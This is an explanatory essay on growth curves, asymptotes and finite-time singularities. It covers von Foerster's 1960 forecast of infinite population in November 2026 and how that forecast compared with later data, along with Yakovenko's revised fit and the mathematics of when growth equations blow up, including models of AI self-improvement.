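# Asymptotes and singularities in extrapolations of long-run growth

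## What does it mean to extrapolate a growth curve to an asymptote?

Extrapolating a growth curve means fitting an equation to past values of some quantity, such as world population or world economic output, and then computing what the equation gives for later dates. An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches ever more closely. The curves of some growth equations have one, and they either flatten towards a fixed level or climb so steeply that they would become infinite at a definite date. Demographers, economists and physicists have argued about what such a line means since at least 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a curve of world population and found that it became infinite in November 2026.

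### Three curves and two asymptotes

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Its formula is A(t) = A₀e^(gt), where A₀ is the starting value and g is the growth rate. The doubling time, ln 2/g, is constant, so a population growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size.

Logistic growth follows an S-curve, A(t) = K/(1 + e^(−g(t − m))), where K is the level that A approaches and m is the date of the inflection point, after which yearly growth slows. Going from a level A to 2A takes (1/g)·ln[2(K − A)/(K − 2A)] years. This is nearly the exponential doubling time while A is small, but it lengthens as A grows and becomes infinite at the inflection point, A = K/2, so a quantity past that point never doubles again. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, illustrate the curve with a pair of sheep on an island. Food is practically unlimited at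 first, but the animals later compete for it, and the flock settles at the number that the island can feed. Sheep numbers in Tasmania followed this pattern after the animals arrived around 1800.

Hyperbolic growth follows A(t) = C/(T − t)^p, a constant divided by a power of the time left before a fixed date T. Each doubling uses up half of the remaining time if p = 1, and about 29% if p = 2. In both cases, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left, reaching zero at T.

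Suppose that a population of 100 million doubles in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These numbers come from Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), an essay on the history of world growth. The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … never exceeds 2,000, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. The population at each doubling lies on the hyperbola A(t) = 200,000/(2,000 − t), where A is in millions of people and t is in years. After ten doublings there are 102 billion people and just under two years left. The twentieth doubling would end about 17 hours before the final date. But the twelfth would already take less than six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy, so the equation stops describing human beings well before the population becomes infinite.

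The table compares this hyperbola with an exponential and a logistic curve that also start at 100 million and reach 200 million after 1,000 years. The logistic curve levels off at 400 million.

| Year | Logistic (millions) | Exponential (millions) | Hyperbolic (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 146 | 141 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,500 | 254 | 283 | 400 |
| 1,750 | 278 | 336 | 800 |
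| 1,875 | 289 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 400 | infinite |

In year 500 the hyperbola is the lowest of the three. Sornette and Cauwels point out that hyperbolic growth in asset prices is likewise slower than exponential growth for most of its course and overtakes it only towards the end.

The level K is a horizontal asymptote, or ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The date T is a vertical asymptote, or pole, at which the fitted equation gives an infinite value. An equation whose solution becomes infinite at a finite date has a finite-time singularity. An exponential curve, extended forwards, has neither kind of asymptote, since it eventually passes every level but is finite on every date. Growth can be faster than any exponential and still have no pole. Whether it has one depends on how strongly the level of the quantity speeds up its own growth. A model with a ceiling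 can also produce a pole. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* starts from the logistic equation, lets the ceiling rise, and shows that if the ceiling rises faster than the population, the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

### From a series of numbers to a date

Extrapolating a growth curve to an asymptote involves five steps: choosing a quantity, fitting a curve to it, extending the curve, finding the asymptote, and interpreting it. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applies all five to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

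His series for world output begins in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, in 1990 dollars) and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. He uses output rather than population because he thinks it better indicates the capacity to innovate, and he starts no earlier because the older estimates are especially conjectural. He then fits a hyperbolic curve to the series. On a graph with logarithmic axes for output and for the years remaining until 2047, the data lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. If the line is extended, output grows without limit as 2047 approaches, reaching $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later.

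That date comes from a more elaborate version of the curve, in which random shocks push growth up and down. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible. Instead, the fitted model gives a median explosion year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output never explodes. That probability assumes the equation is right and will remain so. It leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong or will stop holding, which must be larger by dozens of orders of magnitude.

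The same data can also lead to a ceiling, a pole or no asymptote at all, depending on the curve fitted to them. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2013) describes two analyses of a collection of evolutionary turning points compiled by the forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis found that a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, fitted best and placed the present about halfway through the history of the universe. The inventor Ray Kurzweil re-plotted the data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, which is exponential growth and has no asymptote. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) uses a list of 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, that also goes back to Modis and Kurzweil. It gives the rate of milestones per year as 2.054/(2029 − t), a hyperbola with a pole in 2029. Sandberg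 is wary of all such lists because recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic than remote ones, which alone would crowd the milestones together near the present.

An extrapolation also depends heavily on the first step, the choice of quantity. Technology, for example, could be measured by counting patents or by counting the distinct technology codes that the patent office assigns to them. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of US patents grew exponentially after about 1860, while the number of distinct codes grew linearly up to 1980.

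### Four readings of an asymptote

Most of the disagreement is over the fifth step, where an author can interpret the asymptote as a literal forecast, a real limit, a change of regime or an artefact.

Read as a literal forecast, a pole means that the quantity will become infinite on a particular date. Almost no one defends this. Von Foerster's group chose a Friday the 13th as their date, which suggests that they did not mean it literally. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory has a collapsing universe end in a state of infinite information. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes Kurzweil's definition from his 2005 book, which describes a future period of very rapid and deep technological change and does not require any quantity to become infinite. A ceiling,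 by contrast, can be a literal forecast that comes true, such as that a flock will level off near the number of birds its island can feed.

A real limit is something that would stop the growth whether or not anyone had fitted a curve to it, such as the food on the island. For knowledge, Sandberg considers the possibility that the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts. His argument is firmer for anything that needs material resources. The volume of space that can be reached in a given time grows at most with the cube of that time, so even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could not keep up exponential growth forever. The case for reading a pole as a real limit is less direct. A finite system cannot hold an infinite quantity, so growth has to slow down before the date of the pole. This argument is sound but not very informative, because it applies to every pole, doesn't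 identify a particular constraint, and allows the slowdown to come centuries early.

A regime is a period in which one growth equation with fixed parameters describes the data. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted population and economic output and found both compatible with a pole at 2052, give or take ten years, which they took to signal an abrupt transition to a new regime. They noted that the growth rate of population had already peaked in 1970, some 80 years before the pole, and concluded that the transition had begun. Roodman is more cautious about what comes next. He takes the pole in his own model as a sign that the system is unstable. In his view, output will not become infinite, but it could still grow enormously, most likely because of artificial intelligence, or collapse if growth uses up something it depends on.

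"Change of regime" can have two meanings, which are easily confused. It can mean that the fitted equation will stop applying by the date of the asymptote, which must be true of any equation that gives an impossible value there. Or it can mean that the world will change abruptly at about that time. The second claim needs separate evidence, since an equation can also fail because growth slows gradually.

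The last possibility is that the asymptote is an artefact of the equation, the data or the measure. Bellina and colleagues argue this for poles on mathematical grounds. Their models describe growth as the combination of existing elements into new ones. In continuous time, the models have poles, meaning that they go to infinity at a finite date. When time advances in steps, the same models stay finite at every date, and real systems, which consist of separate people and inventions, are closer to the stepwise version. Roodman agrees that innovations take time to spread and that time lags rule out infinities, but he thinks this changes less than it seems to.

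The population in the worked example supports his point. If it grows in yearly steps, each year adds A²/200,000 million people. Once the population reaches 200 billion, six more steps take it to about 2 × 10²⁴, which is finite but no more possible than an infinite population. The stepwise argument therefore removes the infinite value but not the acceleration, which is what needs explaining.

Bellina and colleagues raise the stronger objection that the models contain no limiting factors. The equations leave out whatever eventually slows growth, such as a shortage of land or a change in how many children people want, so the date of the pole gives almost no information about when growth will slow. Sornette and Cauwels take the opposite view of financial bubbles, and regard the model's breakdown as the most important information it provides. Their mechanism is that investors imitate each other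 until the price depends on nothing else. They can also point to a warning that Sornette's group published in June 2005, which said the US housing market would change radically by mid-2006. Prices peaked in early 2006. One success does not establish a success rate, but the method can be tested on many other bubbles, while world history provides only one case.

Some economists go further and treat a pole as grounds for rejecting the equation. Sandberg describes a paper in which Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen require that, in any plausible theory, knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and was never zero at a finite date in the past. Only exponential growth meets this requirement within the family of equations they study. Sandberg objects that nobody should expect so simple a model to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain points where quantities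 become infinite, and physicists take these to show where the theories stop applying. He thinks how far to trust a growth model depends on how well it fits the past and present at ordinary values. That seems right as a reason to keep such equations, but it gives no reason to believe the dates at which they reach infinity.

### Nine meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is confusing because it refers to both a mathematical property and a family of ideas about the future of technology. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. The right-hand column of the table adds how each meaning relates to an asymptote.

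| Meaning | What happens | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | None needed |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | A pole only if the feedback is strong enough |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | A pole only if the feedback is strong enough |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes into being | None |
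| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | None |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over | None needed; some authors take a pole as a sign of it |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | A pole, taken as the sign of a crisis |
| Inflection point | Growth on an S-curve turns from speeding up to slowing down | A ceiling |
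| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | A pole, taken literally |

Several of these could come true without any remarkable growth curve. In one model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly and eventually surpasses it, which would be a momentous event even without any acceleration.

The phase-transition sense covers changes such as the emergence of multicellular life, in which separate units become parts of a larger whole. Sandberg calls models of such transitions largely qualitative, because the transition cannot be defined precisely enough for calculation without a detailed account of how the parts behave. A pole in a growth curve may suggest that such a transition is near, but the equation does not describe the organisation that would follow.

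The pole matters more in the complexity-disaster sense. Sandberg's examples include a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues in which larger cities create more wealth per head. This drives growth toward a pole, but resources run short before the pole is reached, and growth turns into collapse unless an innovation resets the limits. Each reset delays collapse for less time than the one before, so innovations have to arrive faster and faster.

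The inflection-point sense of "singularity" involves a horizontal asymptote. If knowledge follows a logistic curve towards everything that can be known, the singularity is the moment when knowledge grows fastest, and growth slows from then on. That moment may pass before anyone notices. Sandberg cites David LePoire's attempt to fit such curves to the history of physics. The fit is centred on 1925, which would put the singularity in physics about a century ago.

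## What became of the forecast of infinite population in 2026?

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has passed. The United Nations puts the population at about 8.3 billion, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, and expects it to peak in the 2080s. The forecast is still an unusually good test of extrapolation to a vertical asymptote, because *Doomsday* gives its equation, constants and reasoning, and we can compare them with 66 years of later data.

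### Cooperation instead of competition

The three authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They began with the usual model of population growth, in which the number of people, N, grows by aN a year, where a is births minus deaths per head. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that growth per head, a, falls as N rises, which gives the logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow this curve reasonably well.

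"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" argued that people differ from flies in a bottle because they communicate. In game theory terms, the flies play a nearly zero-sum game against each other. People can form coalitions, and a fully connected humanity would be a single player with nature as its only opponent. A bigger coalition may be better at removing hazards, in which case a rises with N. The paper cited the growth of cities and mass communication as signs of this, and proposed a = a₀N^(1/p), where a₀ and p are constants.

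Yearly growth is then a₀N^(1 + 1/p), so N^(−1/p) falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. The solution is the hyperbola N(t) = C/(T − t)^p, and the paper calls its pole, T, "doomsday".

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out figures that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit gave T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, C = 179 ± 14 billion and p = 0.990 ± 0.009, so that

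N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. As p is nearly 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. (The paper gives the doubling time as 44.5% of the time left, but its own formula gives 50.3%.)

The .87 in the fitted date corresponds to mid-November. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since the fitted date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday.

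"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" treats the year more seriously than the day. It calculates that Charlemagne, given the equation and the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper extrapolates only 4% beyond its last observation, measured in years since the time of Christ. But the population on the curve doubles fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958 and infinitely many times in the next 69 years, so the extrapolation is far larger when measured in doublings.

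Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as then estimated. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, but they were less cautious about extending the curve into the future.

### A projection, a forecast or a joke

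Von Foerster and colleagues also disputed the expectation, held by followers of the economist Thomas Malthus, that population would outgrow its food supply. They argued that technology had kept up for more than 100 generations, through several technological revolutions, and would do so for at least three more. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a constant level, as a thermostat holds temperature. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The methods they listed included heavy taxes on larger families.

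Newspapers and magazines around the world covered the forecast, as MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. TIME wrote in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth.

*Science* printed two batches of letters in response in 1961. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* mentions one from the demographer Ansley Coale. Critics objected that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Arithmetic supports this objection. The growth rate on the curve is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the pole. Fifty births a year per 1,000 people is close to the highest rate that any country has sustained, and it would produce growth of 5% a year even if nobody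 died. The curve passes 5% in early 2007, so biological limits would have ended the fit almost 20 years before the pole even if nobody had wanted a smaller family.

"'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", a follow-up by the same authors, appeared in *Science* in April 1962. In demography, a projection works out what follows from a set of assumptions, while a forecast adds the claim that the assumptions will hold. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is therefore a projection, because it gives the outcome *if* population grows as it has before. But the paper also makes forecasts. It claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years and expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up until then.

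It is hard to tell how much of this von Foerster meant. He had trained as a magician, and he never wrote about demography again. MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers that he once wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* planned to print, and had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, thinks that the doomsday paper was tongue-in-cheek and that Birchenall misses this in a new retrospective on the prediction's successes and eventual failure. On Rocha's reading, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to produce a peoplo-stat. But the doomsday paper says that such a mechanism is extraordinarily difficult to establish and that the task will get harder with time.

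Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* reports that they debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse. Von Foerster's forecast would have succeeded as a warning if it had brought birth rates down, but they have fallen almost everywhere, under governments with very different policies, so it would be hard to give one paper much of the credit.

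### The equation beside the recorded population

The table compares the equation's value at the start of each year with rounded United Nations population estimates. The last column uses unrounded numbers.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Recorded against equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 9% above |
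| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 96% below |

*Science* published two follow-ups to the forecast while it still looked accurate. "Is Doomsday on Target?", by the mathematician James Serrin, appeared in July 1975, and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, appeared in September 1987. Umpleby lists both in his bibliography, *Papers on World Population*. The table shows the 1987 population 9% above the curve, which is consistent with his title. IBTimes UK reports that the equation did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

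By then, however, the growth rate had stopped rising as the equation predicted. On the curve, it rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.5% in 1987. The actual rate was above 2% for much of the 1960s and had fallen below 2% by 1987. Both rates averaged 1.9% over the 27 years, so the population stayed close to the curve even though its growth was slowing. Its lead over the curve was largest in the mid-1970s and was already shrinking when Umpleby described the population as "still ahead".

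Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, puts the peak of the growth rate in the early 1960s, while Johansen and Sornette, working with older data, put it in 1970. According to 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster's picture was right just as it was ceasing to be so. Nobody could have known this in 1960. Total population did not drop below the curve until about 1993, so comparing totals would have supported the equation for some thirty years, although comparing growth rates would have exposed the problem by the late 1970s.

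### Why growth slowed

Population stopped following the forecast's curve because of the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, then birth rates. Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year per 1,000 people, so it grows by 0.2% a year. Better medicine, hygiene and food supply cut deaths to 18, and growth rises to 2.2%. Later, births fall to 17 and deaths to 9, and growth drops to 0.8%.

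Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the population explosion to more children surviving, not to people having more babies. The equation treats births minus deaths as a single quantity that rises with the number of people. If falling deaths cause that rise, it has a limit, because deaths cannot go below zero and so the growth rate cannot exceed the birth rate. The birth rate also fell, since families had fewer children as more of them survived, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities.

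The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, quoted in Rhein-Zeitung. The world's birth rate is slightly less than half its 1960 level. These figures almost exactly match the targets that von Foerster and colleagues set for their peoplo-stat. Some governments pushed birth rates down, but no one ran such a mechanism for the whole world. The population is still growing because large generations born earlier are now having children, and because people live longer.

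The close fit to past population did not test the proposed mechanism, in which cooperation kept improving people's lives without limit. Growth would also speed up if falling death rates were delivering a gain that could happen only once. Total population looks much the same in both cases until that gain runs out. Separate figures for births and deaths can distinguish them, and by 1960 demographers had already seen birth rates follow death rates down in much of Europe. The forecast extrapolated from 100 generations of adequate technology to three more. It was largely right about food, but the growth rate still began to fall within a few years.

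### Yakovenko's revised curve

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, has refitted the curve using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds several patterns of growth where von Foerster's group found one. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with the population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. (The abstract says 2,080, apparently an error.) From then until about 1693, growth followed dN/dt = gN + N²/C, where g is the old exponential rate. The squared term matters more as the population grows, and it gives the curve a pole in the year 3130. A faster curve then took over and soon became a hyperbola, roughly 263 billion divided by the number of years left until 2030.

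Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000, by about 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. That fits his account, but both quantities accelerated over those three centuries, so the correlation cannot show how much one drove the other.

If Yakovenko is right about the earlier centuries, the two-thousand-year fit that impressed von Foerster's group was partly a result of the population estimates available in 1960. Their equation gives about 95 million people in year 0, while his fit gives about 190 million.

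Yakovenko plots 1/N, one divided by the population, against time. On a simple hyperbola this falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the pole. The data follow such a line from about 1800, then bend away from zero after 2000. To describe the bend, he replaces the time left, T − t, with a quantity that never reaches zero:

N(t) = C/√((T − t)² + τ²)

Here τ is a cutoff time that has almost no effect while the pole is far away. The population reaches a finite peak of C/τ at the pole, then falls as a mirror image of its rise. Yakovenko's fit gives τ = 32 years, with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

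Yakovenko explains the cutoff by the length of a human life. On a hyperbola, the time in which the population would multiply by 2.7 at its current growth rate equals the time left until the pole. This time was about 300 years three centuries ago and about 100 years a century ago. He argues that the pattern has to break down once this time is comparable to a lifespan. Its shortest value on his modified curve is 64 years.

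The human lifespan could plausibly explain why the acceleration ended about when it did, but it does not imply that population will peak. In 1996 the physicist Sergei Kapitza applied a similar cutoff to yearly growth instead of to the population itself, and his curve levels off at a ceiling. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's curve because its yearly growth peaks at the pole, whereas actual yearly growth is already declining and the pole is still ahead. The result of Yakovenko's own formula also follows from its construction, since the peak always falls on the date of the pole and the decline always mirrors the rise.

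That date is not very certain. An earlier abstract by Yakovenko (2024), in *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, put the peak in 2026. Johansen and Sornette put the pole in 2052. rf.mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026?* reports that an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99 gives a reasonably good fit, with a pole in about 2100.

The United Nations estimate of 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's maximum, partly because he uses World Bank totals, which run slightly lower. His formula also puts population growth at only 0.4% in 2026, about half the rate in United Nations estimates.

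In the main United Nations projection, world population peaks at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) describes the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, in which population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion in 2056 if current trends continue. They find that fertility is falling in 219 of 236 countries and shows no sign of stabilising in any of them.

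Yakovenko considers his peak roughly compatible with the low scenarios, but his decline is much steeper. The population falls by 2.4 billion in 32 years, compared with 1.9 billion in 47 years in the low scenario.

The main projection may well be too high. China's population is already 9.6 million below the figure the United Nations projected in 2024, and its birth rate lies between the expected and low values. A global peak before the 2080s therefore seems likely. A peak as early as 2030 seems unlikely, because births worldwide still exceed deaths by nearly 70 million a year and only a catastrophe could close that gap in four years. Yakovenko says a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings, so a peak as late as 2050 would still be consistent with them.

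## Which growth equations reach infinity in finite time?

A growth equation has a pole if the quantity it describes reaches infinity in a finite number of years. The simplest family that includes such equations is the power law, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the growing quantity, k is a positive constant and r is the returns exponent. The exponent sets how much A's growth speeds up as A rises. Doubling A raises the amount A grows per year by 41% if r = 0.5, doubles it if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2.

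### Power laws and the date of the pole

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r, so that one side contains only A and the other only time, and integrate from a starting value A₀ at time 0. For every r except 1, this gives

A^(1 − r) = A₀^(1 − r) + (1 − r)kt

The growth rate at the start is g = kA₀^(r − 1). Using g in place of k and solving for A gives

A(t) = A₀[1 − (r − 1)gt]^(−1/(r − 1))

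If r is below 1, the expression in square brackets grows steadily and A rises roughly as a power of time. The curve is a straight line for r = 0 and a quadratic for r = 0.5. The percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but A still eventually passes every level, so it has neither a ceiling nor a pole. With r = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, A quadruples in a century, compared with a 7.4-fold increase at a constant 2%.

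If r equals 1, the formula does not apply, but dividing by A and integrating gives ln A = ln A₀ + kt, which is exponential growth.

If r is above 1, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)g), when A becomes infinite. The curve is the hyperbola C/(T − t)^p, with p = 1/(r − 1). Von Foerster's p of 0.99 therefore corresponds to r = 2.01.

The date formula is easier to follow in terms of 1/g, which is 50 years when growth is 2% a year. On any power law, 1/g changes by the same amount every year, falling by r − 1 if r is above 1. With r = 2, it falls by one year per year and reaches zero after 50 years. Reaching zero takes 100 years with r = 1.5 and 500 years with r = 1.1.

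| r | Years to the pole | Growth rate after 25 years | A after 25 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no pole | 2.0% | 165 |
| 1.1 | 500 | 2.1% | 167 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 2.7% | 178 |
| 2 | 50 | 4.0% | 200 |

After 25 years, A differs by little more than 1% between the first two rows, although only one has a pole. The date of the pole is most sensitive to r when r is close to 1. If the true value of r is 1.05 instead of 1.1, the wait for the pole doubles to 1,000 years. An equal error in von Foerster's exponent would have moved his pole by only three or four years.

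The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and chooses units in which A and its growth rate both start at 1. The pole then falls at t = n. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1, the pole moves later, and the solution (n/(n − t))^n approaches the ordinary exponential e^t. Any exponent above 1 produces a pole, though it may be very far away. Moravec had been surprised that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 was enough to produce one.

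*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) applies the formula to AI, measured by processor performance. In the model, performance doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of 46% a year, until AI matches its human engineers. AI then takes over its own design and r becomes 2, which puts the pole 2.16 years later. Kendiukhov offers these figures only as an illustration, and they depend heavily on the exponent. With r = 1.1 and the same growth rate at the handover, the pole would come 21.6 years later.

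### The blow-up condition

Growth need not follow a power of A. In the general equation dA/dt = f(A), f can be any function that stays positive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on AI systems that help to build their successors, finds the date of the pole by adding up waiting times. When A grows at f(A) per year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. The total time from A₀ to infinity is therefore

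T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, the equation has a pole at T; otherwise, A is finite at every date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and mathematicians know it as Osgood's criterion. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida 2026) gives the rigorous version, which also requires that f is never infinitely steep at finite A. For f(A) = kA^r with r above 1, the integral is 1/((r − 1)g), as before.

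*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) lists two quick tests for a pole. If f never falls as A rises, a pole requires the growth rate f(A)/A to rise without limit as A grows. There is certainly a pole if f(A) grows at least as fast as A^k for some k > 1. The interesting equations pass the first test but fail the second, so these tests don't determine whether they have a pole.

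If dA/dt = cA ln A, where c is a positive constant, A outgrows every exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Its growth rate is c ln A, which rises without limit. Let u = ln A. Then du/dt is the growth rate of A, so du/dt = cu. This means u grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential. If c is 0.01 per year, the number of zeros in A doubles every 69 years. A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, 100 million and 10¹⁶, while its growth rate rises from 2.3% to 37% a year. The solution has no pole because the integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln(ln A), which grows without limit as A does.

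Ord suggests how such an equation could arise. Suppose that A is the number of AI researchers, and that each contributes in proportion to ln A because they benefit slightly from each other's work. Total progress is then proportional to A ln A. Kurzweil made a similar argument about networks, which Sandberg quotes. Doubling the number of users doubles the number of people served, but the value to each rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out faster growth because he thought infinite information unlikely, much as Hakenes and Irmen reject equations with a pole.

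Slightly stronger feedback brings the pole back. Moravec found that dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) gives a double exponential, while dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)² has a pole at t = 1. Substituting u = 1 + ln x turns the first equation into du/dt = u and the second into du/dt = u², so the boundary between r = 1 and r = 2 reappears for u. The same happens with each further nested logarithm. For example, dA/dt = A ln A ln(ln A) gives a triple exponential without a pole, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 creates one.

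We can also infer little from a pole about how large A will be shortly before it. The table compares three equations whose solutions all become infinite at t = 1.

| Equation | Value at t = 0 | Value at t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = e^A | 0 | 4.6 |
| dA/dt = A² | 1 | 100 |
| dA/dt = A(1 + ln A)² | 1 | about 10⁴³ |

In all of these equations, the feedback depends only on A. If its strength also changes with time, the pole may disappear. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) covers equations in which f(A) is multiplied by a time-varying coefficient. There is a pole only if the coefficient's integral over all future time exceeds the amount needed to carry A to infinity.

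With r = 2 and a starting growth rate of 2%, the pole is 50 years away if k is constant. If k fades by 1% a year, the pole comes after 69 years. If it fades by 2% a year, growth is exactly exponential at 2% a year. If it fades by 3% a year, A levels off at three times its starting value. An exponent of 2 can thus lead to a pole, no asymptote or a ceiling, depending on how quickly k fades.

### Why past data cannot verify the condition

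The blow-up condition depends on f at arbitrarily high values of A, but observations extend only to the highest value reached so far. The integral of 1/f up to that value is always finite. Every observation is consistent both with f continuing beyond that value as A², which gives a pole, and with f continuing as a multiple of A, which does not.

Even among simple equations, one that reaches infinity in finite time can be hard to distinguish from one that does not. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year, dA/dt = 0.02A^1.1 has a pole in year 500, while dA/dt = 0.02A(1 + 0.1 ln A) has none. After 100 years they give 9.3 and 9.2, a difference of less than 2%. The population estimates that von Foerster's group used typically lay 7% from their curve, so data of that quality could not distinguish the two. After 200 years the values are 165 and 137, which good data would separate, but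 other pairs of equations would agree for longer.

In Kendiukhov's model, growth is exponential while human engineers of constant ability design AI. Any assumed relation between the engineer's intelligence and progress can reproduce this growth with a suitable k, so the present trend cannot show what will happen after AI takes over the design work. Kendiukhov suggests looking for acceleration during the handover, when AI does part of the work.

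Ord treats measurements of this kind as limited evidence. One useful measurement is the elasticity of f, the percentage by which yearly growth rises when A rises by 1%. If f is a power law, the elasticity equals its exponent r. Ord thinks an elasticity above 1 over some range should make a pole more likely, and one below 1 less likely, but neither is conclusive because growth that is slow at one level of A can become much faster at another. Roodman's fitted model makes an explosion almost certain because its equation fixes the feedback at every level of output, including levels that no economy has reached.

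Evidence about why a larger A speeds up growth can help where a longer series cannot. Researchers can then ask whether that reason would still hold at ten or a thousand times the present level of A.

### Feedback that takes time

In a differential equation, every gain in A speeds up growth immediately, but real feedback takes time to go around its loop. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. He calls the time for one trip around a loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

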